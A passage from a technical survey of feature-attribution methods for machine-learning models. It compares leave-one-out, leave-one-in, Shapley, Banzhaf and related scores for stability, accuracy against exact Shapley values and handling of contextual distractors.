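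On a network that reads MNIST digits, they compared removal-based methods, including leave-one-out, with four methods that use the network's gradients or internal activations. Adding random noise to a digit hardly changed the network's confidence, but it did change the explanations, most of all for LIME and leave-one-out. They concluded that removal-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. Gradient-based methods can be unstable too. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a near-identical image with a predicted probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308 but a very different gradient map.

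These results are weak evidence for ranking the methods. A gradient and a change in probability have different units, so their ratios are not comparable. LIME and SHAP also sample at random, so two explanations of the same input differ slightly, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a large ratio. On tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only LIME and SHAP, mostly on random forests. A forest's output changes in jumps, so the true maximum ratio near a jump is infinite, and the reported figure depends on how close the search came to one.

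*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found that the best-performing method can depend on the measure used. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, SHAP was the most stable method by the local Lipschitz ratio, but a method called LPI kept the same top five features more consistently. LIME appeared to be the least stable, but its scores were the most accurate.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable where the model is not. An explanation used for debugging should show the model's erratic responses, but someone using the model to learn about the world may want an explanation that is more stable than the model.

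### How loose the input bound is

Lin and colleagues checked their bound for input changes on a logistic regression with four features, two of them identical. They explained 50 inputs, moved each one in 50 random directions at each of 50 distances up to 2, and recorded the largest change in the scores at each distance. Every change stayed below the bound, as the proof guarantees. The changes were larger under the conditional rule than with a fixed baseline or marginal draws. They grew with the correlation between the first two features and in proportion to the model's coefficients.

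With the coefficients that generated the data (5, 0, 3 and 1) and a baseline of zero, the bound allows the leave-one-out scores to change by up to 5.9 times as much as the input, but a direct calculation gives a true maximum of 2.56 times. Most of the gap comes from assuming that v(N) and v(N without i) can change at their maximum rates in opposite directions. In a logistic regression, changing any feature other than i moves both in the same direction, so their changes partly cancel. The rest of the gap comes from the second feature, whose score never changes because its coefficient is 0.

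Lin and colleagues ran no experiments on leave-one-in. For this model, the leave-one-in maximum is 1.25, about half that of leave-one-out, because each leave-one-in score depends only on its own feature.

### Leave-one-out beside Shapley, Banzhaf and RISE

The best comparison comes from their experiment on white wines. With 11 features, they could evaluate all 2,048 subsets, so no method had to sample them. They trained neural networks to predict whether a wine's rating was above 6 and explained the predictions for 500 wines. They then added random noise to each wine's feature values, ten times at each of four strengths.

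The table covers three fill-in rules and several training settings. It shows the approximate lowest average Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the noise, as read from their plots. Pearson correlation ignores the overall size of the scores.

| Length of the noise | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
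| 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out was the least stable at every noise level. At a noise length of 1, its scores moved by roughly 0.2 to 0.8, while the Banzhaf scores moved by 0.04 to 0.12. Part of that gap arises because Banzhaf scores tend to be smaller, but their size cannot explain the difference in correlation. The sharper limits that follow from the spectral norms predict this result, but Lin and colleagues' main bound does not.

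The image experiments seem to show the opposite. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had 64 patches, too many to evaluate every subset. Lin and colleagues computed leave-one-out exactly but estimated the Shapley and RISE scores from 10,000 random subsets. The table gives the approximate range of average score changes in their plots.

| Length of the noise | Leave-one-out | RISE | Shapley |
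|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012–0.0018 | 0.015–0.030 | 0.095–0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.015–0.030 | 0.095–0.125 |
| 1 | 0.012–0.018 | 0.015–0.030 | 0.095–0.125 |
| 2 | 0.023–0.038 | 0.015–0.030 | 0.095–0.125 |

When the noise became 20 times as strong, the leave-one-out scores moved about 20 times as far. The Shapley and RISE estimates moved just as far under the weakest noise as under the strongest, so almost all of their movement must come from the random choice of subsets. The experiment therefore gives little information about how exact Shapley values respond to the input, but it matters to users who can only compute estimates. At the weakest noise, Shapley scores estimated from 10,000 model runs moved about 70 times as far as leave-one-out scores from 65 runs.

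On MNIST, at a noise length of 0.1, the ordinary correlation for leave-one-out was about 0.998 or higher, but the rank correlation was as low as about 0.2 in some settings. This is probably because many patches of a digit image are already black, so replacing them with black changes nothing and they all score zero. A little noise then puts these tied patches in an arbitrary order.

### Training a smoother network

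Weight decay penalises large weights during training. This tends to lower the network's Lipschitz constant L, because L cannot exceed the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Lin and colleagues therefore expected weight decay to make explanations more stable, and trained networks on four datasets, using four or five strengths of weight decay for each.

Input noise changed the scores less when the model was trained with stronger weight decay. This held for leave-one-out, Shapley, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME on the wine data and MNIST. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, covered only leave-one-out, Shapley and RISE, with similar results.

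Weight decay gave a moderate gain for leave-one-out on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover every strength of weight decay, so even the strongest reduced the movement by no more than about half. Accuracy changed little on three of the datasets, but heavy weight decay could reduce it on Imagenette.

Smaller weights can also make a network's outputs less extreme, which shrinks all the scores and therefore how much they change. This cannot fully explain the results on the wine data and MNIST, where the correlations also improved. For the CIFAR-10 Shapley estimates, the improvement must come mostly from reduced sampling noise, since the input noise had almost no visible effect on them.

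### Two models that agree on the data

To test model stability, Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions, one with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with 0, 5, 3 and 1. If the first two columns are identical in the data, the models make the same prediction for every realistic input, although one uses the first column and the other uses the second.

The two models' Shapley scores were almost the same under the conditional rule but could differ greatly with a fixed baseline or marginal draws. When Lin and colleagues lowered the correlation between the columns to 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the models began to disagree on realistic inputs, and the advantage of the conditional rule shrank. At a correlation of 0, all the features are independent, so conditional and marginal draws are the same. Leave-one-out, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME gave similar results.

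With identical columns and a fixed baseline of zero, swapping the models moves the first column's entire leave-one-in score to the second column and leaves the other scores unchanged under each of the rules below. The distance between the two lists of scores is therefore √2 times the size of the score that moved. The averages assume that the features follow standard normal distributions, as in the experiment.

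| Rule | Average distance | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.43 | 1.41 |
| Shapley | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| Banzhaf | 0.49 | 1.24 |
| Leave-one-in | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Leave-one-in has the smallest maximum because the output with no features is 0.5, and no probability is more than 0.5 away from that. It has the largest average because the first column always has room to move the output when it is alone, while in the full input the other features have often already pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. But no rule is more stable than another in relative terms, since each one moves all of the credit from one column to the other.

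The conditional rule makes both schemes' scores completely stable under the swap. As in the example of the flats, leave-one-out then gives both columns a score of zero, and leave-one-in gives each column credit for all the information in the pair. Neither explanation shows which column the model uses.

### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

An explanation should change when the model changes completely. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. After each step, they compared the new scores with the originals. They repeated the test with ten random seeds, or three for Imagenette.

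On the wine data, the correlation fell to nearly zero for leave-one-out, Shapley, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME once every layer was random. It stayed at about 0.5 for two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Both multiply a measure of the network's sensitivity by the input's values (or their difference from a baseline), so part of the original pattern can remain even in a random network.

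Lin and colleagues say their bound for model changes suggests this result, but the bound is only an upper limit, so it allows large changes in the scores but doesn't require them. The test does show that the removal-based scores depend on what the network has learned. Leave-one-in scores also depend only on the network's outputs, so they would probably pass too.

### Refitting the model on resampled data

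None of these tests retrains a model on slightly different data, as a company does when it updates one. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, retrained a model of mobile-phone prices this way, but they explained a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. In their version, v(S) is the variance of the model's predictions across the dataset when only the features in S vary and the rest stay at a baseline. A feature's score is its share of the total variance.

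They use "stability" in a sense from game theory. A set of scores is stable if no group of features receives less than the variance the group produces by itself. They report the range of stable scores for each feature, which they call a stability band. When features only reinforce each other, the band runs from the leave-one-in score up to the leave-one-out score. A wide band means that there are many acceptable ways to divide the credit, not that the scores vary between runs or datasets.

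The price model is linear and uses data on 807 phones. For a linear model, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the two ends.

| Feature | Leave-one-in | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.300 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Storage | 0.160 | 0.300 | 0.439 |
| Battery | 0.059 | 0.163 | 0.267 |
| Main camera | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| Front camera | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
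| Memory, screen size | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a linear model with a fixed baseline makes a single prediction, each feature gets the same score under both schemes. The scores differ here because the quantity being explained is variance. If two features tend to raise the predicted price of the same phones, they produce more variance together than the sum of what each produces alone. Leave-one-out adds all of that extra variance to each feature's score, while leave-one-in adds it to neither.

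Delbianco and Tohmé then drew 50 bootstrap samples, new datasets made by drawing rows from the original with replacement, and refitted the model on each. The middle 90% of a feature's Shapley shares covered a range of 0.050 on average, compared with 0.054 for the usual SHAP summary, which averages the absolute scores of individual predictions. This difference is too small, on a single dataset, to favour either method. The ranking by Shapley share was also steady, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the original ranking.

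On average, 74% of the refitted shares fell inside the original bands. This probably understates how stable the scores are, because two of the seven features, memory and screen size, have bands of zero width, so any nonzero share counts as outside. Delbianco and Tohmé did not report how much the ends of the bands varied, so the experiment does not show whether leave-one-in or leave-one-out is more stable under resampling.

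The link between the bands and the two schemes fails for their second model, a tree ensemble that forecasts retail orders from 15 features. Its leave-one-in scores add up to 2.39 times the total variance, and no division of the credit satisfies every group of features. They did not repeat the bootstrap test on this model.

### Measured differences and predicted ones

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, computed leave-one-out and leave-one-in scores for the same 1,000 photographs and three networks. They covered each image in ten steps, once starting with the lowest-scoring patches and once with the highest-scoring. A better ranking produces a larger gap between the network's average confidence in the two cases. The gap was 14.9 percentage points for leave-one-in and 13.3 for leave-one-out. These figures measure how well the scores identify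 the patches the network relies on, but they do not show which scheme is more stable.

Most of the evidence that leave-one-out scores are less stable under input noise than exact Shapley, Banzhaf and RISE scores comes from the wine experiment. The image experiments show that exact leave-one-out scores can be steadier than sampled estimates of the other three. The benefit of the conditional rule when the model changes has been measured for leave-one-out, but only on artificial data.

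Theory predicts that leave-one-in scores respond less to input noise than leave-one-out scores, but are more exposed to model changes when the baseline is fixed. It also predicts that averaging the two schemes, as the layer-1 score does, reduces noise. None of these experiments measured the stability of leave-one-in, equal surplus or layer-1 scores. Lin and colleagues could have done so in the wine experiment without running the model again, because the 2,048 subsets they evaluated for each wine include all the ones these scores need.

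## Experiments that compare cheap scores with exact Shapley values

The layer-1 score and similar rules are fast to compute, and they give the same scores in every run if the fill-in values are fixed. But with more than a few features, they ignore most subsets. To measure the resulting error, researchers have compared these scores with exact Shapley values, which they can compute only for models with about 20 features or fewer.

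### The layer-1 score on five datasets

*Shaping Up SHAP* compares the two sets of scores for support vector machines (SVMs), random forests and multilayer perceptrons. It covers every test input in four datasets, but only ten inputs in the Credit Card data, where 23 features form 8.4 million subsets.

Two measures describe the agreement. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. R² compares the sizes of the scores:

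R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between layer-1 and Shapley scores) / (sum of squared differences between the Shapley scores and their average)

An R² of 1 means the scores are identical. An R² of 0 means layer-1 is no closer to the Shapley values than giving every feature the same score, and a negative R² means it is further away. The table gives averages over the inputs.

| Dataset (features) | Tau, SVM | Tau, forest | Tau, perceptron | R², SVM | R², forest | R², perceptron |
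|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (13) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movie (19) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Adult (12) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Dry Bean (16) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit Card (23) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Shaping Up SHAP* concludes that the rankings are almost the same and that the sizes are very similar in most cases. That is true of Boston and Movie, but it overstates the agreement for the other three datasets. A tau of 0.64 means that 18% of feature pairs are in opposite orders, or about 45 of the 253 pairs in the Credit Card data.

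The two measures can also disagree. For the SVM on Adult, the sizes of the scores match almost perfectly, yet about 15% of feature pairs are in opposite orders. Presumably several features have scores close to zero, so tiny errors reorder them. For the SVM on Dry Bean, the median R² is 0.51 but the mean is −0.07, so some inputs must have a strongly negative R².

### Could larger interactions explain the failures?

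If both scores use the same values of v, only interactions among 3 to n − 1 features can make them differ. A simple case shows how quickly such interactions lower R². Suppose the whole output comes from one interaction of size m among t of the n features. The Shapley value gives each member m/t, while layer-1 gives each member m/2 and then corrects all n features equally. The gap between members and non-members is therefore t/2 times as large as it should be, so

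R² = 1 − (t/2 − 1)²

This gives an R² of 1 for a pair, 0.75 for three features, 0 for four and −1.25 for five, whatever the value of n. If m is positive, the ranking is still right in every case, because both methods score the members above the non-members. An R² near zero can therefore mean that layer-1 exaggerates the differences between features without changing their order.

The random forest on Credit Card may have failed for this reason. A path through a decision tree can test many features in turn, which creates interactions among all of them, and the forest had the lowest tau on four of the five datasets. This is only a hypothesis, because *Shaping Up SHAP* did not measure the interactions and leaves the question of which models suit the approximation to future work. The tau of 0.64 also shows that exaggeration can't fully explain the failure. R² can also be very low when an input's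 Shapley values are all nearly equal, because the denominator is then tiny and even small errors lower R² sharply.

Approximation saved the most time where exact calculation was slowest. For the SVM on Dry Bean, an explanation took 0.03 seconds with layer-1, 0.28 with Kernel SHAP limited to 2,000 subsets, and 7.4 with exact calculation over all subsets. For the random forest on Adult, exact values took only 0.1 seconds, so a user would have little reason to approximate them. Layer-1 is most useful for models with hundreds of features, but nobody can check its scores against exact values for models that large.

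### Using one scheme or both

Leave-one-in alone approximates the Shapley value poorly. In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) tested it and "k-complete" scores on random forests and SVMs for 243 datasets with up to nine features. A k-complete score averages a feature's marginal contributions over context sizes 0 to k − 1, with equal total weight for each size. It equals leave-one-in when k is 1 and the Shapley value when k is the number of features. Leave-one-in had the largest error of these scores, especially with more features, and the error fell as k rose.

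Accuracy also depends on which subsets a method evaluates. Ferrettini and colleagues grouped features by their correlations and evaluated only subsets within the groups. When this method evaluated a quarter of all subsets, it took about as long as k = 2 but was more accurate than k = 3. But they represented missing features by retraining the model without them, so their results may not apply to explanations of a model that is already trained. They also did not test leave-one-out.

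Hiraki and colleagues compared rules that start from each scheme, using the California Housing data, which has eight features describing districts in the 1990 census. They trained a neural network and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict house values, and filled in missing features with the marginal rule. They measured error as the average absolute difference from the exact Shapley value, divided by the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

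For the neural network, equal surplus and ENSC both had fairly large errors. ESENSC, which averages them and gives zero to inactive features, was about as accurate as Permutation SHAP, a common sampling method, for both the neural network and XGBoost.

The improvement from averaging makes sense, because the two rules err in opposite directions. If two of ten features have an interaction of 1, each of the two has a Shapley value of 0.5. Equal surplus gives each of them 0.1 and ENSC gives each 0.9, so the average equals the Shapley value. For an interaction of three features, equal surplus is off by −0.23 and ENSC by +0.47, so their average is off by 0.12.

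Permutation SHAP adds the features one at a time in random orders and averages their marginal contributions. Hiraki and colleagues ran it with 10 × (2n + 1) evaluations, which covers ten orders, each forwards and backwards. With 16 features that is 330 evaluations, compared with 34 for ESENSC and 65,536 for the exact values. One order and its reverse split every pair interaction correctly, so both methods' errors come from interactions among three or more features. Permutation SHAP's errors are random and shrink with more orders, but ESENSC's are systematic, and running it longer doesn't reduce them.

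The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Kernel SHAP had by far the largest error for the neural network, even with eight features, where the SHAP library's default budget covers all 256 subsets. Hiraki and colleagues suggest that the error comes from fitting the regression on sampled subsets. If they used the default budget, however, the error must have another cause, such as different background rows. ESENSC also compared favourably with TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree models without sampling subsets. TreeSHAP's error may therefore reflect a different fill-in rule, in which case it accurately computed the Shapley values of a different v.

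### What the added noise features test

Hiraki and colleagues studied larger inputs by adding columns of random numbers to the eight real features before training. They compared the scores with exact Shapley values for 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 features, and measured computing time for up to 512 features.

For most methods, the average error fell as the number of features rose. Hiraki and colleagues point out that this may result from how the error is measured, because features that contribute little tend to have small scores and small errors, and those small errors lower the average. The effect is easy to calculate for layer-1, which gives the same scores as ESENSC when every feature is active. Suppose the only interaction involves three features and has a value of 1.

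| Number of features | Total error over all features | Average error per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.051 |

The average falls by a third even though the total error grows, because a larger share of the correction goes to features outside the interaction.

Noise columns also make the task easier than 16 informative features would. A well-trained model's output depends little on them, so the important interactions are still among the original eight features. With 16 useful features, a model could combine many more of them, and ESENSC gets these larger interactions wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of ESENSC's accuracy on large real datasets.

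The noise columns matter less for the timing results, because the number of evaluations does not depend on whether a feature is useful. With 512 features, ESENSC needs 1,026 values of v, while Permutation SHAP needs 10,250 at the same setting as before. The measured time for ESENSC grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

### Why proportional rules blow up

Hiraki and colleagues also tested rules that divide the total in proportion to the features' individual scores. The simplest one gives feature i

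(its leave-one-in score / the sum of all leave-one-in scores) × (v(N) − v(∅))

This rescaling works badly when some scores are positive and others negative, as often happens in explanations of predictions. In Hiraki and colleagues' example, v(∅) is 0, feature 1 alone gives 10, feature 2 alone gives −9, and both together give 15. The leave-one-in scores add up to only 1, so the rule multiplies each score by 15. Feature 1 gets 150 and feature 2 gets −135, although no value of v is above 15 or below −9.

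A small change in v(2) shows what this does to stability.

| v(2) | Proportional scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 150 and −135 | 17 and −2 |
| −9.5 | 300 and −285 | 17.25 and −2.25 |
| −10 | undefined | 17.5 and −2.5 |
| −10.5 | −300 and 315 | 17.75 and −2.75 |

The Shapley values move by 0.25 at each step, while the proportional scores double and then change sign. Even a small change in v can change the proportional scores by an arbitrarily large amount, because their denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. The FESP weight w has a similar sum in its denominator, so FESP scores can be just as unstable when there are three or more features.

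Hiraki and colleagues tried to repair the reversal of signs by switching to a complementary formula whenever the leave-one-in scores and the total have opposite signs. At v(2) = −10.5, the repaired rule gives more sensible scores of 12.5 and 2.5. But at v(2) = −9.5 it still gives 300 and −285, so feature 1's score drops by almost 290 when v(2) falls by 1. In the experiments, the repaired rule had much the same pattern of errors as an unrepaired one. Both could be far from the Shapley values and were among the least accurate methods for XGBoost.

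A third rule, the adjusted Gately value, avoids most of this trouble by mixing the two schemes:

α × (leave-one-in score) + (1 − α) × (leave-one-out score)

The weight α is the same for every feature and makes the scores add up to the right total. If all interactions involve the same number of features, t, then α is 1 − 1/t and the scores are exactly the Shapley values. Layer-1 is exact only for pairwise interactions. The rule also gives null features a score of zero, because their leave-one-out and leave-one-in scores are both zero. The rule was very accurate for the neural network and slightly less so for XGBoost. But α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when interactions of different sizes partly cancel. In that case the rule switches to a proportional formula, which has the same risk of extreme scores.

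### Is the Shapley value the right target?

In all these experiments, any difference from the Shapley value counts as an error. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that the Shapley value is not the best way to rank features. Its equal weights make the scores add up to the right total, but a ranking does not need this, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged.

They judge a ranking by how quickly its top features recover the prediction. They add features one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest absolute score, and sum the distances between v and the full prediction at each step. A lower total is better. They use the conditional fill-in rule.

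One model in these experiments is 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the output is −0.5. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect an output of 2.1, an error of 2.6, and someone who knows only x₂ would expect −3.8, an error of 3.3, so x₁ is the better feature to learn first. The Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ are 2.7 and −3.2, which rank x₂ first by absolute value. The leave-one-out scores are 3.3 and −2.6, which rank x₁ first.

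With two features, leave-one-out always gives the best order by this measure, because the error after keeping one feature equals the size of the other's leave-one-out score. Kwon and Zou also tested linear models with 100 equally correlated features, where no such guarantee applies. Leave-one-out again recovered the prediction fastest and leave-one-in slowest, with the Shapley value between them. The table gives the results at a correlation of 0.6 for leave-one-out, Shapley and WeightedSHAP, which Kwon and Zou propose.

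| Method | Total recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The last column measures how far estimated scores are from the true ones. These errors are why Kwon and Zou call leave-one-out the most unstable of the marginal contributions, though also the most informative. The instability comes from their estimation method, which trained a neural network to approximate v under the conditional rule and then sampled subsets. With a fixed baseline, leave-one-out needs neither step and has no estimation error.

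WeightedSHAP tries several semivalues and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. In the experiments on real data, it chose from 13 sets of weights, including leave-one-in, leave-one-out and Shapley, to minimise the recovery error. Because Shapley is one of the options, WeightedSHAP can't do worse than Shapley on that measure, so doing better there is weak evidence in its favour. It also reached lower prediction errors with fewer features on four regression datasets and higher classification performance on four others, but these tests, like the recovery error, add the top-ranked features one by one. The main comparisons on real data don't include leave-one-out, so they don't show whether it would have done as well alone. Choosing the weights separately for each input can also reduce input stability, because two similar inputs can get different weights and therefore quite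 different scores.

Equal surplus was one of the less accurate substitutes for the Shapley value in Hiraki and colleagues' neural-network test, but both it and FESP did better than existing methods in Condevaux and colleagues' image and text tests. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but a large distance from the Shapley value is not enough reason to reject a rule.

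The Weber set is another family that Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend. It contains every set of scores that can be produced by averaging each feature's marginal contributions over orders of the features, with any weights on the orders. The Shapley value weights all orders equally. In every member of the Weber set, the scores add up to the right total and null features get zero. Layer-1 scores can fall outside the Weber set, for example when a null feature gets a negative score, so even scores close to the Shapley value can lack a property that every member has.

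### Close scores can still be unstable or misleading

Close agreement with exact Shapley values is weak evidence that a score is stable. A quick-to-compute score that is always within 0.1 of the Shapley value can still differ by up to 0.2 between two inputs whose Shapley values are the same. ESENSC can jump in this way when a feature's tiny effect disappears. Even a score that matched the Shapley value exactly would be only as stable as the Shapley value itself, and in Lin and colleagues' wine experiment the exact Shapley scores changed considerably under strong noise. Conversely, layer-1 scores with fixed fill-in values are identical in every run, even for the Credit Card forest, where they matched the Shapley values poorly.

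Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva warn in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent the relative influence of features for some models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes cases in which exact Shapley values assign no importance to critically important features, and says that this casts doubt on the conclusions of thousands of papers that rely on SHAP. It adds that some proposed alternatives can also give unsatisfactory results.

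A model with two yes-or-no features shows how this can happen. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is 4 if x₂ is 0 and 0 if x₂ is 1. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees an output of 1, so changing x₂ makes no difference.

| Feature | Leave-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley and layer-1 |
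|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Layer-1 matches the Shapley values exactly, but both give zero to x₁, which guarantees the output, and −0.5 to x₂, which makes no difference to it. The zero for x₁ is the average of two opposite effects. Learning x₁ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while learning it after x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

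The Shapley values are calculated correctly, since someone who does not know x₁ does learn something from x₂. But they are the wrong scores for finding which feature keeps the output at 1. Leave-one-out identifies that feature here, even though its scores are further from the Shapley values.

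## Tests where a feature's effect depends on what else is present

In the last example, x₁ had a negative leave-one-in score and a positive leave-one-out score. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies the opposite pattern in image classifiers. Some regions of an image raise a class's score when little else is visible but lower it in the full image.

### Contextual distractors

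Nagarajan and colleagues call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the otherwise complete image lowers the score of the class being explained, which means its leave-one-out score is negative. The predicted class can stay the same. The definition sets no condition on the region's effect in smaller contexts, so its leave-one-in score can be positive.

Suppose a picture consists of three cat patches and one red marker, and v is the score for "cat". Each cat patch adds 3 to v. The marker adds 2 by itself, and each visible cat patch lowers the marker's contribution by 1.

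| Cat patches already visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the marker | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The marker's leave-one-in score is 2 and its leave-one-out score is −1. Its Shapley, Banzhaf and layer-1 scores are all 0.5, because every interaction in this example involves only two features. The 0.5 alone doesn't show that deleting the marker would raise the score for "cat" from 8 to 9.

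Nagarajan and colleagues assume that a distractor's average contribution never rises as the context grows. Under this assumption, they prove that shifting a semivalue's weight toward larger contexts never raises the distractor's score, because the contributions that gain weight are no larger than those that lose it. Of all semivalues, leave-one-in therefore gives a distractor its highest score and leave-one-out its lowest.

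They warn that a score based mostly on large contexts may not show that a feature supports the class when less of the image is visible, while a score based mostly on small contexts may not show that the same feature counts against the class in the complete image.

### A red marker on dogs and cats

To test this, they trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. They put a red marker on every dog picture, on 30% of the cat pictures and on none of the bird pictures. The marker points mainly to "dog", but it also rules out "bird", which is presumably why it can count as evidence for "cat" when little of the animal is visible.

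They divided each cat picture into 64 patches and used the network's raw "cat" score, before conversion to a probability, as v. For each picture, they drew 2,000 random sets of patches without the marker and measured the effect of adding it to each. The table compares the fifth of the sets with the lowest "cat" scores and the fifth with the highest.

| Network | Marker's effect in weak contexts | Marker's effect in strong contexts |
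|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.351 | −0.373 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.917 | −1.331 |

Nagarajan and colleagues kept only pictures that showed the change of sign, 100 for each network, so the change is not a finding. Each patch had an even chance of being visible, so nearly all the sets contained about half the patches, and "weak" and "strong" do not refer to context size.

A second experiment on the same pictures did vary how many other patches were visible. Each patch outside the marker was visible with probability p, and the whole marker counted as one feature. The scores are points on Owen's curve, which runs from the leave-one-in score at p = 0 to the leave-one-out score at p = 1. The table shows how much the marker's average score changed from its value at p = 0.2.

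| Network | p = 0.35 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.65 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.53 | −1.13 | −1.61 | −1.84 |

The score fell at every step, as the assumption requires. The experiment did not reach either end of the curve, so it did not measure the leave-one-in and leave-one-out scores themselves.

### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare semivalues with the least core, a way of dividing credit that is "stable" in the same game-theoretic sense as Delbianco and Tohmé's stability bands. This fourth sense of "stable" is unrelated to repeatability.

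Delbianco and Tohmé's strict condition, that no group of features gets less credit than it achieves alone, is often impossible to satisfy. The least core lets every group fall short by up to ε, and uses the smallest ε for which some division exists. If v(∅) is zero, the scores must add up to v(N), and for every group S

the sum of the scores in S ≥ v(S) − ε.

In the earlier example, A and B duplicate each other, so each produces 2 alone and they produce only 2 together. The least core gives each 1, so ε is 1. C and D, which work only together, share a credit of 3, and any split without negative scores is acceptable. The least core can therefore contain many sets of scores, and a program needs another rule to pick one. Choosing the scores with the smallest sum of squares gives C and D 1.5 each.

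The least core uses the scores from both schemes to bound each feature's credit. Its condition for a single feature requires that feature's credit to be at least its leave-one-in score minus ε. Its condition for all the other features together requires the credit to be at most the leave-one-out score plus ε. For the red marker in the four-patch example, the credit must be at least 2 − ε and at most −1 + ε. This is possible only if ε is at least 1.5, and at that value the marker gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

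Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a semivalue exceeds the least-core credit of a distractor by at least

semivalue − leave-one-out score − ε.

By the two conditions above, ε is at least half the difference between the leave-one-in and leave-one-out scores. For the Shapley value, the guarantee is therefore positive only if the Shapley value is above the average of those two scores. This happens when a feature helps in most contexts and becomes harmful only when almost all the other features are present. If the feature's effect declines steadily as others are added, as in the four-patch example, the theorem does not guarantee any difference.

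In the marker experiment, the Shapley value still gave the marker more credit. The table shows the average score of a marker patch.

| Network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

These results do not test the theorem directly. With 64 patches there are 2⁶⁴ conditions, so Nagarajan and colleagues imposed only 6,400 of them, chosen at random, plus those for the empty and full sets. Each random group contained about half the patches, so the sample almost certainly missed the group the proof relies on, which has every patch except the marker. Least-core scores can also differ between runs because the groups are sampled at random, even though the scores are "stable" in the game-theoretic sense.

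### Distractors in ordinary photographs

Salient ImageNet is a collection of photographs in which people have judged whether the regions a classifier relies on belong to the main object. Nagarajan and colleagues searched it for regions outside the main object that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. They found 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. In a partly masked picture of a stove, for example, adding the fire lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley method nevertheless gave the fire a score of 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85.

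As controls, they used 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the prediction but did not show the change of sign.

| Network and type of region | Average Shapley score | Average least-core score | Share with a higher Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
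| ViT-B/16, controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The extra Shapley credit is thus specific to the distractors. But the two groups of regions came from different selection procedures, and Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the change of sign may not be the only cause of the difference. The least core also gave the distractors clearly positive scores on average, so it reduced their credit without identifying them as harmful, whereas leave-one-out identifies distractors by definition.

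These experiments show how much the methods disagree about the same feature. This disagreement is about what the scores mean, not how stable they are across runs, inputs or models. None of the experiments repeated an explanation or disturbed an input to see whether the scores changed.

### Leave-one-out as the reference for language models

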